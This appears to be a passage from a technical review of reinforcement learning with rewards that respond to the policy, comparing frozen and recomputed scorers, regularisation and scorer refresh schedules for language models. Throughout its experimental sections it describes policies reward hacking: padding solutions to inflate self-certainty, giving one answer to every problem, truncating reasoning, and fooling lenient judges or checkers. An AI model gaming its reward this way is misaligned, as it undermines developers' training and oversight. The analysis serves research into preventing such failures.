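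The missing factor is learning that carries over between prompts. All prompts use the same network, so an update on one prompt changes the answers to others. Suppose a policy wrongly answers 0 with probability 0.60 on each of three prompts. On a fourth, it answers correctly with probability 0.55 and answers 0 otherwise. Each update shifts a prompt's log-odds towards the labelled answer by p(1 − p), the gradient of the majority-vote reward, where p is the current probability of answering 0 on that prompt. Half of each prompt's shift also carries over to each of the other prompts. The table shows how often the policy answers 0 on the fourth prompt.

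| Updates | Stored labels | Recomputed labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 45% |
| 3 | 51% | 51% |
| 5 | 50% | 72% |
| 10 | 40% | 90% |

After three updates, 0 has become the majority answer on the fourth prompt. The stored label still rewards the correct answer, which recovers as the policy becomes more certain on the other three prompts and their influence fades. The recomputed label switches to 0, and the mistake becomes permanent. The same mechanism also helps if the policy learns a sound method from the three prompts and the fourth starts with a wrong majority, because recomputing then replaces the wrong label with the right one.

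This account fits what He and colleagues found: runs on 32 or 128 prompts stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more collapsed. Stored labels don't fully protect against collapse, though, because they constrain the model's answers only on the prompts that have them. When the same team made 1,024 updates on labels from a single round of sampling, accuracy on separate test problems fell to zero.

### Stable policies and optimal policies

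A more general theory covers any reward that responds to the policy. It began with *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which studies predictions that alter what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extended the idea to policies that change their own rewards and the way their environment responds.

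Write V(π, π′) for the expected reward of policy π under the rewards that policy π′ brings about. There are two natural goals:

- A performatively stable policy π_S gives the highest value of V(π, π_S) over all π. If training freezes the rewards that π_S brings about and starts again, it has nothing to improve.
- A performatively optimal policy gives the highest value of V(π, π). It takes into account how the rewards would respond to a different policy.

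The usual stop-gradient update looks for a stable policy, and the term it drops is what separates a stable policy from an optimal one.

Mandal and colleagues show the difference between a stable policy and an optimal one with two actions, a and b. If the policy chooses a with probability θ, the rewards are 0.5 − εθ for a and 0.5 + εθ for b. With ε = 0.2, the policy with θ = 0.25 earns an average of 0.525, the highest possible. But b then has a reward of 0.55 and a only 0.45, so retraining moves the policy to θ = 0, where it always chooses b. That policy is stable, but it earns only 0.5.

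A policy can be stable, meaning that training leaves it unchanged, without attracting nearby policies. For example, if the reward for an answer is the probability that the policy gives the same answer again, a policy that answers 12 half the time and 15 the other half is stable because both answers earn 0.5. But at a 51 to 49 split, the more common answer earns more, so training moves the policy further from an even split.

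Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, give a method for reaching the optimal policy. It changes the policy slightly in random directions, lets the rewards respond to each changed version, and estimates the full gradient from the resulting differences in value. The method provably works if regularisation is strong relative to how much the rewards respond to the policy. Halving the permitted error requires about sixteen times as many evaluations.

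When a policy scores itself, the optimal policy may also be the wrong goal. The optimal policy is the one that gets the highest reward after the scorer has changed in response to it, and a policy can achieve that by making the scorer give higher scores to the same answers. A policy that is stable but not optimal may then give better answers.

### Why regularisation makes retraining converge

Suppose developers alternate between training a policy fully against a frozen scorer and updating the scorer in response to that policy. Without regularisation, the expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, so a tiny change in the rewards can move the best policy from one extreme to another. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which retraining switches the model's parameter between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly the data respond to the model.

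Regularisation adds curvature, so the best policy moves only in proportion to the change in the rewards. The change in the policy then changes the rewards again. If each change is smaller than the last by at least a fixed factor, the loop is a contraction and converges to a single stable point. In the analysis by Perdomo and colleagues, that factor is

(sensitivity of the data to the model) × (smoothness constant of the loss) / (curvature)

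and retraining converges if it is below 1. More curvature also tightens their limit on the distance between stable and optimal points.

For a numerical example, let x be how much a policy flatters the user compared with some baseline, so x can be negative. Developers retrain the scorer after each round to discourage whatever the last policy overused. Each unit of flattery then earns 1 − x_old, where x_old is the last policy's amount, and a regularisation charge of λx²/2 applies as well. The best new policy is

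x_new = (1 − x_old) / λ

Each change in x is −1/λ times the previous change, so full retraining converges if λ is above 1. The table also includes a scorer that gives more reward to whatever is already common, at 1 + x_old per unit. The last column is for gradient steps of size 0.25 instead of full retraining, with the scorer updated after every step.

| Reward per unit | λ | x under full retraining | x with small steps |
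|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − x_old | 2 | 0, 0.5, 0.25, 0.38, 0.31 (converges to 0.33) | 0, 0.25, 0.31, 0.33, 0.33 (converges to 0.33) |
| 1 − x_old | 0.5 | 0, 2, −2, 6, −10 (diverges) | 0, 0.25, 0.41, 0.50, 0.56 (converges to 0.67) |
| 1 + x_old | 0.5 | 0, 2, 6, 14, 30 (diverges) | 0, 0.25, 0.53, 0.85, 1.20 (diverges) |

Smaller steps prevent divergence when the scorer counteracts changes in the policy, because the divergence then comes from overcorrecting. When the scorer reinforces those changes, smaller steps only delay divergence. Majority votes and confidence rewards are mostly reinforcing, so training with them requires a stronger penalty or an outside signal, not just a lower learning rate.

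With the agreement reward, two possible answers and a fixed reference policy, retraining is a contraction whenever the penalty weight β is above 0.5. If the reference is an even split and β = 1, a policy that starts at 60% for one answer converges to 50%. If β = 0.25, the same policy converges to 98%, and one that starts at 40% converges to 2%. The loop converges for both values of β, but with the weaker penalty the result depends on the starting policy.

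Mandal and colleagues prove convergence for problems with several steps and a finite number of states. Their regulariser penalises the squared share of time spent on each state and action, with later time counting for less. With 100 states, a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward sensitivity of 0.1, the theorem guarantees convergence only if the regularisation strength, λ, exceeds 24 million, even if only the rewards respond to the policy. In their experiments on a small grid, λ = 1 was enough when the other agents responded smoothly, but retraining failed to converge when they responded abruptly. The theorem is more useful for showing that stronger regularisation and gentler responses help than for choosing λ.

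### Letting one learner move more slowly

In many runs, the policy and the scorer both learn all the time. Vivek Borkar's 1997 paper *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales* gives conditions under which such a pair converges. Write x for the fast learner, y for the slow one, and a and b for their step sizes:

x ← x + a (h(x, y) + noise)

y ← y + b (g(x, y) + noise)

Both step sizes shrink towards zero, and b shrinks fast enough that b/a also goes to zero. For example, at update n, a could be 1/n^0.6 and b could be 1/n. By the ten-thousandth update, the slow learner's step size would be about a fortieth of the fast learner's.

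The slow learner's y hardly changes in the time the fast learner's x takes to settle at f(y), the point that suits the current y. As y moves, x therefore stays close to f(y), and the analysis reduces to two simpler problems. If x settles for every frozen y, and y settles when x is replaced by f(y), the two together converge, provided both stay bounded and the noise averages out.

A small example shows why the speeds matter. Let y be how much a scorer favours a style, and x how much the policy uses it. The policy moves towards the scorer's preference, so h = y − x. The scorer's preference reinforces itself but falls when the policy overuses the style, so g = 2y − 3x. Start with x = 0 and y = 1, and leave out the noise. If both step sizes are 0.1, x and y spiral outwards, reaching about 198 and 230 after 100 updates. If the scorer's step size is 0.01 instead, x is 0.43 and y is 0.36 after 100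 updates, and both are about 0.02 after 300.

Either learner can be the slow one, but the choice changes what the loop computes. With a slow scorer, the policy nearly finishes optimising against each version of the scorer, as in repeated retraining, and has more time to exploit the scorer's errors. With a slow policy, the scorer stays accurate for the outputs the policy currently produces. A scorer that stays frozen for a long period and then changes completely is not slow in Borkar's sense, because it moves in large jumps.

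### Tracking a reward that drifts from outside

If user preferences keep changing, the training loop may have no final point to converge to. A more suitable measure is dynamic regret, the total shortfall compared with the best policy for each round's reward. A guarantee on dynamic regret depends on a variation budget, a limit on how much the rewards or the best policies change over the whole run.

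Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Drift*, derive such a bound for a learner with an entropy bonus, which rewards it for keeping its choices varied. Let λ be the weight of the bonus and ξ the distance that the best policy moves in a round. The regret in that round is at most about

C₁ ξ/λ + C₂ λ

for constants C₁ and C₂. A small λ makes the learner slow to leave an outdated choice, while a large λ makes it needlessly random. Choosing the best constant λ gives a total regret proportional to the square root of (number of rounds × total drift). Ignoring constants, 10,000 rounds with a total drift of 100 give a regret of 1,000, or 0.1 per round. If the best policy moves by 1 in every round, the regret per round stays at 1 however long training lasts. They also propose raising λ after drift and lowering it in calm periods, but their derivation requires step sizes that never fall, and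 they tie the step size to λ. The proof therefore doesn't cover the lowering.

Two runs with the same total drift can differ in difficulty. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (Zhang, Imani and Lan, 2026) studies drifting Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard model of states, actions and rewards. It separates the total length of the drift from its acceleration and from changes in which action is best. Suppose one reward rises steadily from 0 to 1 during a run, while another goes through five smooth cycles between −0.05 and 0.05. Both travel a total distance of 1, but the measure of acceleration is 0 for the steady reward and about 31 for the cycling one. Old estimates of the cycling reward soon point in the wrong direction. Near-ties add a separate difficulty. A drift of 0.02 can change which of two actions is better if they are worth 0.50 and 0.49,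 but not if they are worth 0.9 and 0.1. When Zhang and colleagues used estimates of these quantities to adjust learning, the gains were largest where rewards oscillated or the best action often switched.

*Non-Stationary Functional Bilevel Optimization* (Bohne, Petrulionyte et al., 2026) extends regret bounds to nested learners, where an outer model depends on the solution found by an inner one. The method averages the outer model's last w gradients. A longer window reduces noise but includes gradients from older parameters. Regret per round vanishes only if the total variation grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

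These bounds suit drift from outside causes, such as a vendor's update or a change in public taste, better than drift that the policy itself causes. Regret compares the policy with alternatives under the rewards that occurred, but a different policy would have produced different rewards. In the example with actions a and b, the stable policy has zero regret in every round because both actions earn 0.5, yet it earns 0.025 less per round than the policy with θ = 0.25. A policy that always gives the same wrong answer also has no regret under a majority-vote reward.

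The variation budget causes a related problem. The size of outside drift doesn't depend on the learner, but when the policy causes the drift, a higher learning rate can increase it. The budget then depends on the method it should help to choose. A small total drift may only mean that the policy became certain of a wrong answer early on.

### Assumptions that fail for large networks

Most of these proofs treat the policy as a table in which each probability can change independently, or something close to it. A large network cannot do this, and the carry-over example shows how much that can matter. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) explains that the earlier convergence proof fails even for linear approximations, because the regularised objective is no longer strongly concave. The paper provides a new proof for that case, but not for neural networks.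 Mandal and colleagues warn that a stable policy might not exist with general function approximation. Fu and colleagues also analyse only a linear model and leave transformers, the networks behind current language models, to future work.

The reward may not change smoothly with the model either. With a very large number of samples, the majority-vote reward for an answer jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as that answer becomes the most common, so no finite sensitivity constant can bound the change. Perdomo and colleagues show that a similar threshold can leave a problem with no stable point, so that retraining alternates between 1 and 0.

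Borkar's theorem requires the fast learner to settle at a single point for each frozen version of the slow learner. A network may have many such points, and which one it reaches can depend on its starting weights and the order of its data. The theorem also requires step sizes that shrink to zero, but a policy whose learning rate shrinks to zero can't follow a reward that keeps drifting.

A practical alternative to proving convergence is to measure how far the policy moves between successive scorer updates, using the same prompts each time. Mandal and colleagues plot such a distance in their grid experiments. If this distance keeps shrinking, the loop is probably converging, but only a test against correct answers or fresh human judgments can show whether it is converging to a good policy.

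## Choosing between a frozen and a recomputed reward

Two teams have each trained language models on the models' own judgments, comparing judgments frozen at the starting model with judgments recomputed from the current policy. Only the frozen version failed in the first team's experiment, and only the recomputed version failed in the second team's. The results may differ because the first team froze a scoring function and the second froze a list of answers.

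### A frozen confidence score fails

Zhao and colleagues used self-certainty as the reward and compared two runs. The untrained base model scored every reply throughout training in one run, and the current policy scored its own replies in the other. They don't say which model they trained in this test, but their default was Qwen2.5-3B with 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. They cut the batch to 224 replies per update, a quarter of the usual size.

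Around update 100, the policy in the frozen run learned to add a second, already solved problem to its answer. Its replies grew sharply longer and validation accuracy collapsed. The recomputed run stayed stable.

A model can raise its reward by adding an easy worked problem to its solution, because self-certainty is an average over tokens. If the base model's self-certainty averages 12 over a hard solution and 20 over an easy worked problem of the same length, the combined average is 16, even though the answer is no better. A frozen scorer gives the same gain at every update, so training keeps strengthening the habit.

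With a recomputed reward, the policy also becomes more confident in its ordinary solutions. If their average rises to 19, the same addition lifts the score only to 19.5. This may be why the recomputed run didn't go the same way, though Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation. Recomputing can give only partial protection, because GRPO can magnify small differences in score. The collapse of the 7-billion-parameter model involved a similar habit. Even before training, that model tended to solve the given problem and then start on an unrelated one, and the recomputed reward made this more common.

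The stable run is also weak evidence about long training. At the default of seven replies per problem, 224 replies cover 32 problems, so the frozen run failed after about 3,200 problems, less than half a pass through the data. The main runs with the recomputed reward lasted one pass, and a comparison run lasted two. At the end of training, the policy's self-certainty still separated its correct answers from its wrong ones, more clearly than in a policy trained on the correct answers. In later, longer experiments, training with recomputed confidence rewards also collapsed.

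### Recomputed majority labels fail

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the majority-vote reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. Each update used 16 problems with 32 replies to each. With training on DAPO, a set of 17,398 mostly competition-level problems, accuracy on three held-out tests roughly doubled and peaked after about 400 to 600 updates. The peak was about 75% of the final level reached by training on correct answers. Accuracy then collapsed, and by update 1,200 the policy was giving the final answer 1 to every problem, along with incoherent text.

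As accuracy fell, the reward and the KL divergence from the base model both rose suddenly. One pass through DAPO takes about 1,087 updates, so accuracy began to fall before training had covered every problem once. Repeated training on the same questions can't have caused the decline. The carry-over between problems described earlier is a more likely cause.

In a second version, the team stored the base model's majority answer to each problem before training and used these answers as labels. Training stayed stable and reached comparable accuracy.

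The choice of problems also affected whether training collapsed. Shafayat and colleagues used recomputed labels on only the easiest third of DAPO and saw no collapse in three passes, which is about as many updates as one pass through the full set. The reward quickly settled near 0.9, which left the policy little to gain from becoming more consistent. On 12,000 easier problems from MATH, training collapsed only after more than two passes, or about 1,500 updates. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO but stayed stable on MATH.

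### Scoring functions and stored labels

One hypothesis is that the two results differ because a frozen scoring function can score any text, while a stored label specifies one answer to one question. Training against the function can find replies that it overrates. With a stored label, padding or confident wording earns no reward unless the reply ends in the specified answer, so the main remaining flaw is that some labels are wrong.

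Recomputed votes have a different weakness. Shafayat and colleagues point out that a policy can get the highest possible reward by giving the same answer to every problem. Suppose the stored labels are right on 60 of 100 problems, and 1 is both the label and the correct answer for two of them.

| Policy | Accuracy | Reward from recomputed votes | Reward from stored labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the correct answer | 100% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
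| Always gives the stored label | 60% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always answers 1 | 2% | 1.00 | 0.02 |

Recomputed votes can't distinguish between the three policies, and the last one may be the easiest to learn because it requires no mathematics. Stored labels give that policy almost no reward. But they also favour the second policy over the first, so the label errors become part of the training target. A policy might still become more accurate than its labels, because a sound method that produces the 60 correct labels is easier to learn than 40 unrelated mistakes. This is less likely if the mistakes follow a pattern.

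The two experiments alone don't establish the hypothesis because they also differed in model, data, algorithm and type of reward. Neither team ran a clean test, which would use one model and one set of problems to compare four rewards: a frozen function, a recomputed function, stored labels and recomputed labels.

In one run by He and colleagues, accuracy on separate test problems fell to zero despite stored labels. This is evidence against the claim that label error is the only problem left when labels are stored. Large and varied training sets, like the one Shafayat and colleagues used, may reduce this risk, but no experiment has isolated the effect.

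### Making a frozen function behave more like a label

If the hypothesis is right, a frozen function should become safer when its score can no longer rise unless correctness changes. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, came close to testing this. They started with a Qwen3-4B policy and a critic, a second network that predicts from the text so far whether the final answer will be correct. An answer-checking program had marked the roughly 560,000 replies used to train both. The team then froze the critic and used its score at the end of each reply as the only reward.

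The critic was good by ordinary standards, scoring a correct reply above a wrong one 96% of the time on replies from a late version of the policy. But among replies to the same problem with the same outcome, it tended to give longer ones lower scores, with a correlation of −0.43. A policy trained on the raw score exploited this and stopped reasoning before it answered.

Li and colleagues next used 512 marked replies to estimate the length bias and subtract it. With this corrected score as the reward, accuracy climbed above that of a policy trained with the answer checker, then fell. Accuracy held when they added a threshold, so that the reward was 1 if the corrected score was above 0.5215 and 0 otherwise. Three runs of 310 to 378 updates with this reward matched training with the answer checker.

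If two correct replies have corrected scores of 0.95 and 0.80, a continuous reward favours the first and so strengthens whatever feature separates them, even one unrelated to correctness. With the threshold, both earn 1. A wrong reply that scores above 0.5215 also earns 1, so the threshold doesn't remove every loophole. The threshold rule and the answer checker gave different results on 6.6% of the 512 marked replies.

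The critic's results also show that a high score on a fixed test doesn't make a scorer safe to train against. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for the case where a policy learns from pairs of replies. Let Δ be the policy's log-probability margin for the better reply, relative to the reference policy, and let β be a constant. If the judge picks the wrong reply, the gradient of the loss changes by

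β∇Δ

This change varies in direction and size from pair to pair. Unrelated errors can partly cancel out, while errors with a common cause, such as a preference for length, can add up. Two judges that are each right 90% of the time may therefore train quite different policies. The pairs that matter also come from the policy as it changes, so a fixed test set may not resemble them. The paper offers this as a possible reason why test accuracy and training results diverge, but does not measure the effect.

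### A frozen judge that stayed accurate

Frozen reward functions don't always fail. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with a frozen judge of about 26 billion parameters. The judge reads a problem and a reply, but not the reference answer, and estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. The researchers calibrated these probabilities on 1,024 labelled replies from other models, so that answers scored 0.8 should be correct about 80% of the time.

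Each of the 100 training updates used 32 problems with eight replies to each, for a total of 25,600 replies. The team measured calibration error by sorting the replies into ten groups by predicted probability and averaging the gaps between predicted and actual accuracy, weighted by group size. The error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a second judge built on the same underlying model but whose probabilities came from its next-token predictions.

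Both judges were frozen, so these figures compare two ways of getting a probability from a model. They show that a frozen judge can stay fairly accurate while the policy changes, at least for 100 updates, but not that it is better than a recomputed one.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 after training |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Second frozen judge | 75.5% |
| Calibrated frozen judge | 76.8% |
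| Correct answers | 76.9% |

The 1.3-point difference between the two judges is within the noise. There were no signs of reward hacking with either judge. If the policy had learned to fool a judge, its average reward should have risen above its true accuracy. Instead, the reward stayed below accuracy throughout, by 4 to 6 points with the calibrated judge and 9 to 13 points with the other.

Calibration probably wasn't what prevented hacking. The team calibrated the judge with a formula whose output always increases with the original probability, so it can't change which of two replies scores higher. If a judge overrates padded answers, it will still rank them too high after calibration. The formula does change the size of the gaps between scores, which affects training here because the algorithm subtracts the group average without dividing by the spread.

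The length of the run doesn't fully explain the good result either. In the frozen run by Zhao and colleagues, the policy had found its exploit after about 22,400 replies, slightly fewer than the 25,600 here. A more plausible reason is that the judge was about fifteen times the size of the policy and directly assessed whether the final answer was correct, whereas self-certainty only measures confidence in the text. But the evidence comes from one training run per reward, on mathematics alone, and the run ended before the policy had seen every training problem once.

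The judge did worse on harder problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor ran 50 updates on 1,758 problems that the starting policy mostly failed. On average, the judge gave an answer a 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were. It overestimated because its calibration data contained a different mix of easy and hard problems. The policy doesn't seem to have learned to exploit the judge, since the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted stayed at 9 to 10% throughout. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems, which would fix the probabilities without retraining the judge.

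### Training with a reference answer

When the training data include a reference answer, the policy can no longer earn a high reward by giving the same answer to everything, but a frozen scorer can still cause problems. In *NOVER* (2025), the policy writes out its reasoning, and a second copy of the model, the proxy, measures how likely the reference answer is after that reasoning. The method works on tasks whose answers a simple program can't check, such as open-ended questions and translation.

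With a frozen proxy, some training runs failed by producing very long, garbled reasoning, and others failed because the reasoning shrank to about one keyword. Synchronising the proxy with the policy helped a great deal. Every 100 updates, the proxy's new weights became 90% of its old weights plus 10% of the policy's. The proxy changes slowly under this rule, since its starting weights would still make up about 35% of it after 1,000 updates.

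Synchronised runs still occasionally ended in overlong reasoning. The scoring formula may be part of the reason. It uses

perplexity = exp( −(average log-probability per token of the reference answer) / N ), where N = 1 + log(number of reasoning tokens)

and rewards low perplexity. Suppose the average log-probability is −2. With 100 tokens of reasoning, the perplexity is 1.43. With 1,000 tokens it falls to 1.29, although the reasoning has made the reference answer no more likely. Synchronising the proxy doesn't close this loophole. Training became stable when the method combined synchronisation with a bonus for replies that had both lower perplexity and shorter reasoning than others in the group, and withheld both rewards from replies in the wrong format. So the comparison supports refreshing the proxy, but not relying on that alone.

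*NOVER* also tested frozen judges on general reasoning questions. The base 7-billion-parameter model scored 20.7%. Training with a lenient language-model judge lowered this to 3.8%, because the policy learned to give vague answers that the judge accepted. A stricter prompt for the judge gave 21.6%, and a model trained to check answers gave 30.0%. The policy sometimes exploited this trained checker by writing only the first steps of a solution and prompting the checker to finish the calculation. The full method with the synchronised proxy reached 36.6%.

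A recomputed reward can cause problems even alongside a reliable answer checker. In *Know When to Explore*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) added a reward based on the policy's current certainty and found that the policy exploited it in early experiments. They then scaled certainty to between 0 and 1 within each group and multiplied it by 0.05. A correct answer earns 1, so certainty can no longer make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one. In a group with no correct answers, however, the replies' rewards differ only in certainty, so certainty determines the advantages.

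A model can also be trained on one reward and then the other. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B for one pass on recomputed self-certainty and a second pass rewarding correct answers. It reached 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% after two passes rewarding correct answers. Averaging the advantages from the two rewards during a single pass gave 63.2%, slightly below the 63.6% from rewarding correct answers alone.

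### A better scorer or a changing one?

A recomputed reward may work better just because its later versions are more accurate. *SEEA-R1* (2025), on agents that act in simulated environments, compared a frozen reward model with one trained alongside the policy. Success rates with the frozen model started high but fell in later iterations, while those with the other model kept rising. But the frozen model had not been trained for the task, so it is unclear whether the advantage came from updating the reward model as the policy trained or from training it at all.

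*EvoRS* (2026) makes a more informative comparison. Its method revises a reward system for open-ended tasks during training, changing the criteria, how it scores them and how it combines the scores. In a control run, a new policy trained with the final version of that system from the start. The control scored 0.7 points lower than the full method on one benchmark and 5.1 points lower on another, CoSER. If the final system were better at every stage, the control should have done at least as well. The earlier versions were probably better suited to the mistakes the policy was making at the time. Revising only the criteria also lost most of the advantage, scoring 0.4 and 4.5 points below the full method.

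Some methods fall between stored and recomputed labels. *Co-rewarding* (2025) takes labels from a slowly updated teacher, so a sudden change in the policy doesn't immediately change its rewards. *ConsistRM* (2026), which trains a model to judge pairs of answers, combines the model's current votes with labels stored in earlier rounds. Unlike methods that fix labels at the start, both can correct an early mistake. They also limit the influence of one unusual vote.

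### Costs and a decision table

A frozen scoring function still has to score every new reply, so freezing saves only the compute needed to retrain it. In the main runs by Agnihotri and Kapoor, scoring took 146 seconds of a 340-second update. Stored labels take less compute to use, since the program only has to compare two answers.

When the policy scores itself, a frozen reward can take more compute or memory than a recomputed one. Self-certainty from a frozen copy requires holding that copy in memory and running it over each reply, while training already computes the current policy's token probabilities. Recomputed majority votes also use replies that training has already generated, whereas storing labels for all of DAPO at 32 samples per problem would take about 557,000 extra replies, as many as a full pass of training produces.

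Most rows in the following table are based on one or two experiments, so the run lengths are those that teams have tested, not safe limits. "Outside truth" means correct answers or labels that don't come from the policy.

| What the reward measures | Outside truth | Length of run | Cost of re-scoring | Choice the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority answer | None | A few hundred updates, or longer on easy problems | Almost none | Either; recomputed votes are simpler |
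| Agreement with the majority answer | None | More than about 400 updates on hard, varied problems | Almost none; storing labels needs one extra round of sampling | Stored labels, with tests on separate problems |
| The policy's confidence in its reply | None | One or two passes through the data | Little, because training computes the probabilities anyway | Recomputed |
| The policy's confidence in its reply | None | Longer | Little | Neither by itself; add correct answers |
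| Likelihood of a reference answer | Throughout training | Up to thousands of updates | About 5% of training time | Refreshed periodically, with a control on length |
| Correctness, according to a strong separate judge | Labels for calibration | About 100 updates | Over 40% of each update | Frozen, with checks on the policy's latest replies |
| Chance of success, according to a trained critic | Checked answers before training | 300 to 400 updates | No extra pass | Frozen, with a length correction and a threshold |
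| Quality of open-ended replies, according to a rubric | Usually none | One full training run | Judge calls for every reply | A reward system that changes during training |

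## Setting how often the scorer is refreshed

A scorer copied from the policy can also lag behind it. Developers then have to choose how far it should lag and whether to update it in jumps or gradually.

### Hard copies, moving averages and guards

The simplest schedule copies the policy's weights into the scorer every T updates, where T is the refresh period. The reward is frozen between copies. The scorer's age rises from zero to T − 1 updates and resets to zero at the next copy, so with T = 200 the scorer is about 100 updates old on average.

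The idea comes from deep Q-learning, in which a network learns to estimate the total future reward of each possible action. The training target is the reward just received plus the network's own estimate for the next state, so each update to the network also changes the target. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih and colleagues (2015) trained an agent to play Atari games, using a separate copy of the network, called the target network, to compute the targets. They refreshed the copy every 10,000 updates. Every target also included the game's real score, so the agent never learned from the copy's estimates alone.

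A second schedule moves the scorer a little at a time. If θ stands for the policy's weights and φ for the scorer's, an exponential moving average applies

φ ← τφ + (1 − τ)θ

after each update, with τ just below 1. The policy from k updates ago has a weight of (1 − τ)τ^k in this average, and the average age is τ/(1 − τ) updates. With τ = 0.999, that is 999 updates. A hard copy would need a refresh period of about 2,000 updates to lag as far behind, and it would change all at once.

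That lag applies to long runs. After 200 updates with τ = 0.999, the starting weights still make up 82% of the average, so a slow average in a short run is close to a frozen scorer.

A guarded handoff adds a test to either schedule. Before the policy replaces the scorer, the training program compares the two on some measure of quality and keeps the old scorer if the new one does worse. If that comparison is unreliable, a worse scorer can still replace a better one.

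### One audio model as actor and critic

In *AudioRSI* (October 2026), Fan, Ren and colleagues tested a refresh schedule in detail. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open model that accepts sound as well as text, on multiple-choice questions about recordings. For each question, the model writes eight replies, each with reasoning and an answer. A copy of the model, the critic, receives the recording and two of the replies, and picks the one with better reasoning or declares a tie.

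A win earns 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. The critic's reward for a reply is the average over its comparisons with the other seven, and the total reward is

(1 if the answer is correct) + (1 if the format is correct) + (critic's reward)

The critic compares every pair twice, once in each order. A constant bias towards the first reply therefore raises all eight rewards equally and doesn't change the advantages.

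Every run in the study rewarded correct answers, which limited the critic's influence. If two replies are in the right format but only one has the correct answer, the wrong one's total reward can at most equal the correct one's. That happens only if the wrong reply wins all its comparisons and the correct reply loses all of its own. When all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, only the critic's scores distinguish between replies in the right format.

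By default, the critic receives the policy's current weights every 200 updates. Fan and colleagues argue that changing the critic at every update would make the reward unstable, while changing it too rarely would let it fall behind the policy it judges. Their safeguard allows the weights to be copied only if the policy answers at least as many questions correctly as the current critic does on one training batch.

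That batch contains eight questions. If the current critic would answer 75% of all questions correctly and its proposed successor 70%, and each answers the eight questions once with independent errors, the worse successor passes the guard 52% of the time. A successor that is right 80% of the time fails the guard 29% of the time. With eight answers per question, the worse successor would pass about 30% of the time. The guard also tests how well a model answers questions, while the critic is used to compare reasoning. None of the ablation runs turned the guard off, so its contribution is unknown.

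A refused handoff also leaves the old critic in place for another T updates, so the actual refresh period can be longer than the nominal one.

### Does the refresh period make a difference?

Fan and colleagues tried five refresh periods in runs of up to 6,400 updates, which allowed between 6 and 128 handoffs. They measured accuracy on MMAU test-mini, a set of 1,000 held-out questions about sounds, music and speech.

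| Source of the reasoning reward | Accuracy on MMAU test-mini |
|---|---|
| Critic refreshed every 50 updates | 74.6% |
| Critic refreshed every 100 updates | 75.6% |
| Critic refreshed every 200 updates | 76.1% |
| Critic refreshed every 500 updates | 76.0% |
| Critic refreshed every 1,000 updates | 75.1% |
| Frozen external judge | 75.1% |
| None (correct answers and format only) | 74.6% |

They describe the results for the five periods as an inverted U and explain it as a trade-off between a stable reward and an up-to-date one. The explanation is reasonable, but the data can't establish the shape, because each row is a single training run and the differences are small. The best period beat the worst by 15 questions out of 1,000 and the 500-update period by one question.

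An accuracy near 75% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Every model answered the same questions, so some of this error cancels when comparing two of them. The remaining error depends on how many questions only one of the two got right. With 100 such questions, the standard error of the difference would be 1.0 point, and with 200 it would be 1.4. The 1.5-point gap between the best and worst periods would be significant at the 5% level only if there were fewer than about 60 such questions, which would be a high level of agreement for two separately trained models.

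Picking the best of the sweep's five scores also risks mistaking chance for a real difference. If each pair of models differed on 100 questions, five models of equal ability would still show a spread of about 1.6 points between the highest and lowest scores, slightly more than the sweep found. The rise and fall in the scores is also weak evidence, because five different scores in random order would rise to a peak and then fall 12% of the time (14 of the 120 possible orders). None of these figures include the variation between training runs with different random seeds, which could be just as large. Detecting a half-point difference would take about 15,000 questions at the same rate of disagreement, as well as several runs per setting.

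The results show that with correct answers in the reward, no refresh period from 50 to 1,000 updates caused a collapse, and accuracy varied little across that range. They don't show what would happen without correct answers, or at the two untested extremes, a critic refreshed at every update and a permanently frozen copy of the starting model.

The frozen judge in the table was a different model, Ke-Omni-R, so the comparison changes both the judge and the schedule, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge. Ke-Omni-R, which the outcome-only run produces, scored 74.6%, while the untrained Qwen model scored 65.2% on the same test. The frozen judge was therefore better at answering the questions than the first self-critic, and any disadvantage it had appeared later. Accuracy with the refreshed critic was higher at every checkpoint after update 2,000, though the gap nearly closed around update 5,000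 before widening again. Neighbouring checkpoints come from the same run, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs would.

The evidence that the critic helped at all is somewhat better. On three other benchmarks, where the team tested only the 200-update period, the model trained with the critic scored 0.4, 1.4 and 3.1 points above the outcome-only model. These runs also used one seed.

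The critic also changed how the model writes. Phrases that justify the chosen answer appeared in 22.2% of its replies, compared with 3.5% for the outcome-only model. Another audio model, GPT-4o Audio, rated its reasoning better than the outcome-only model's in 74.7% of comparisons. This could reflect better reasoning, or a bias toward explicit, confident wording that GPT-4o Audio shares with the critic. Three people agreed with the critic's verdicts in a blind check of only four cases.

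### Moving averages in NOVER and RLP

*NOVER*, described earlier, combines a periodic refresh with a moving average. Every 100 updates, it sets the proxy's weights to a blend of 90% their old values and 10% the policy's current weights. After many refreshes, the weights in the blend are on average 900 updates old just after a refresh and 1,000 just before the next. A moving average applied at every update with τ = 0.999 has almost the same lag. The full method, which also controls the length of the reasoning, trained stably for more than 200,000 steps.

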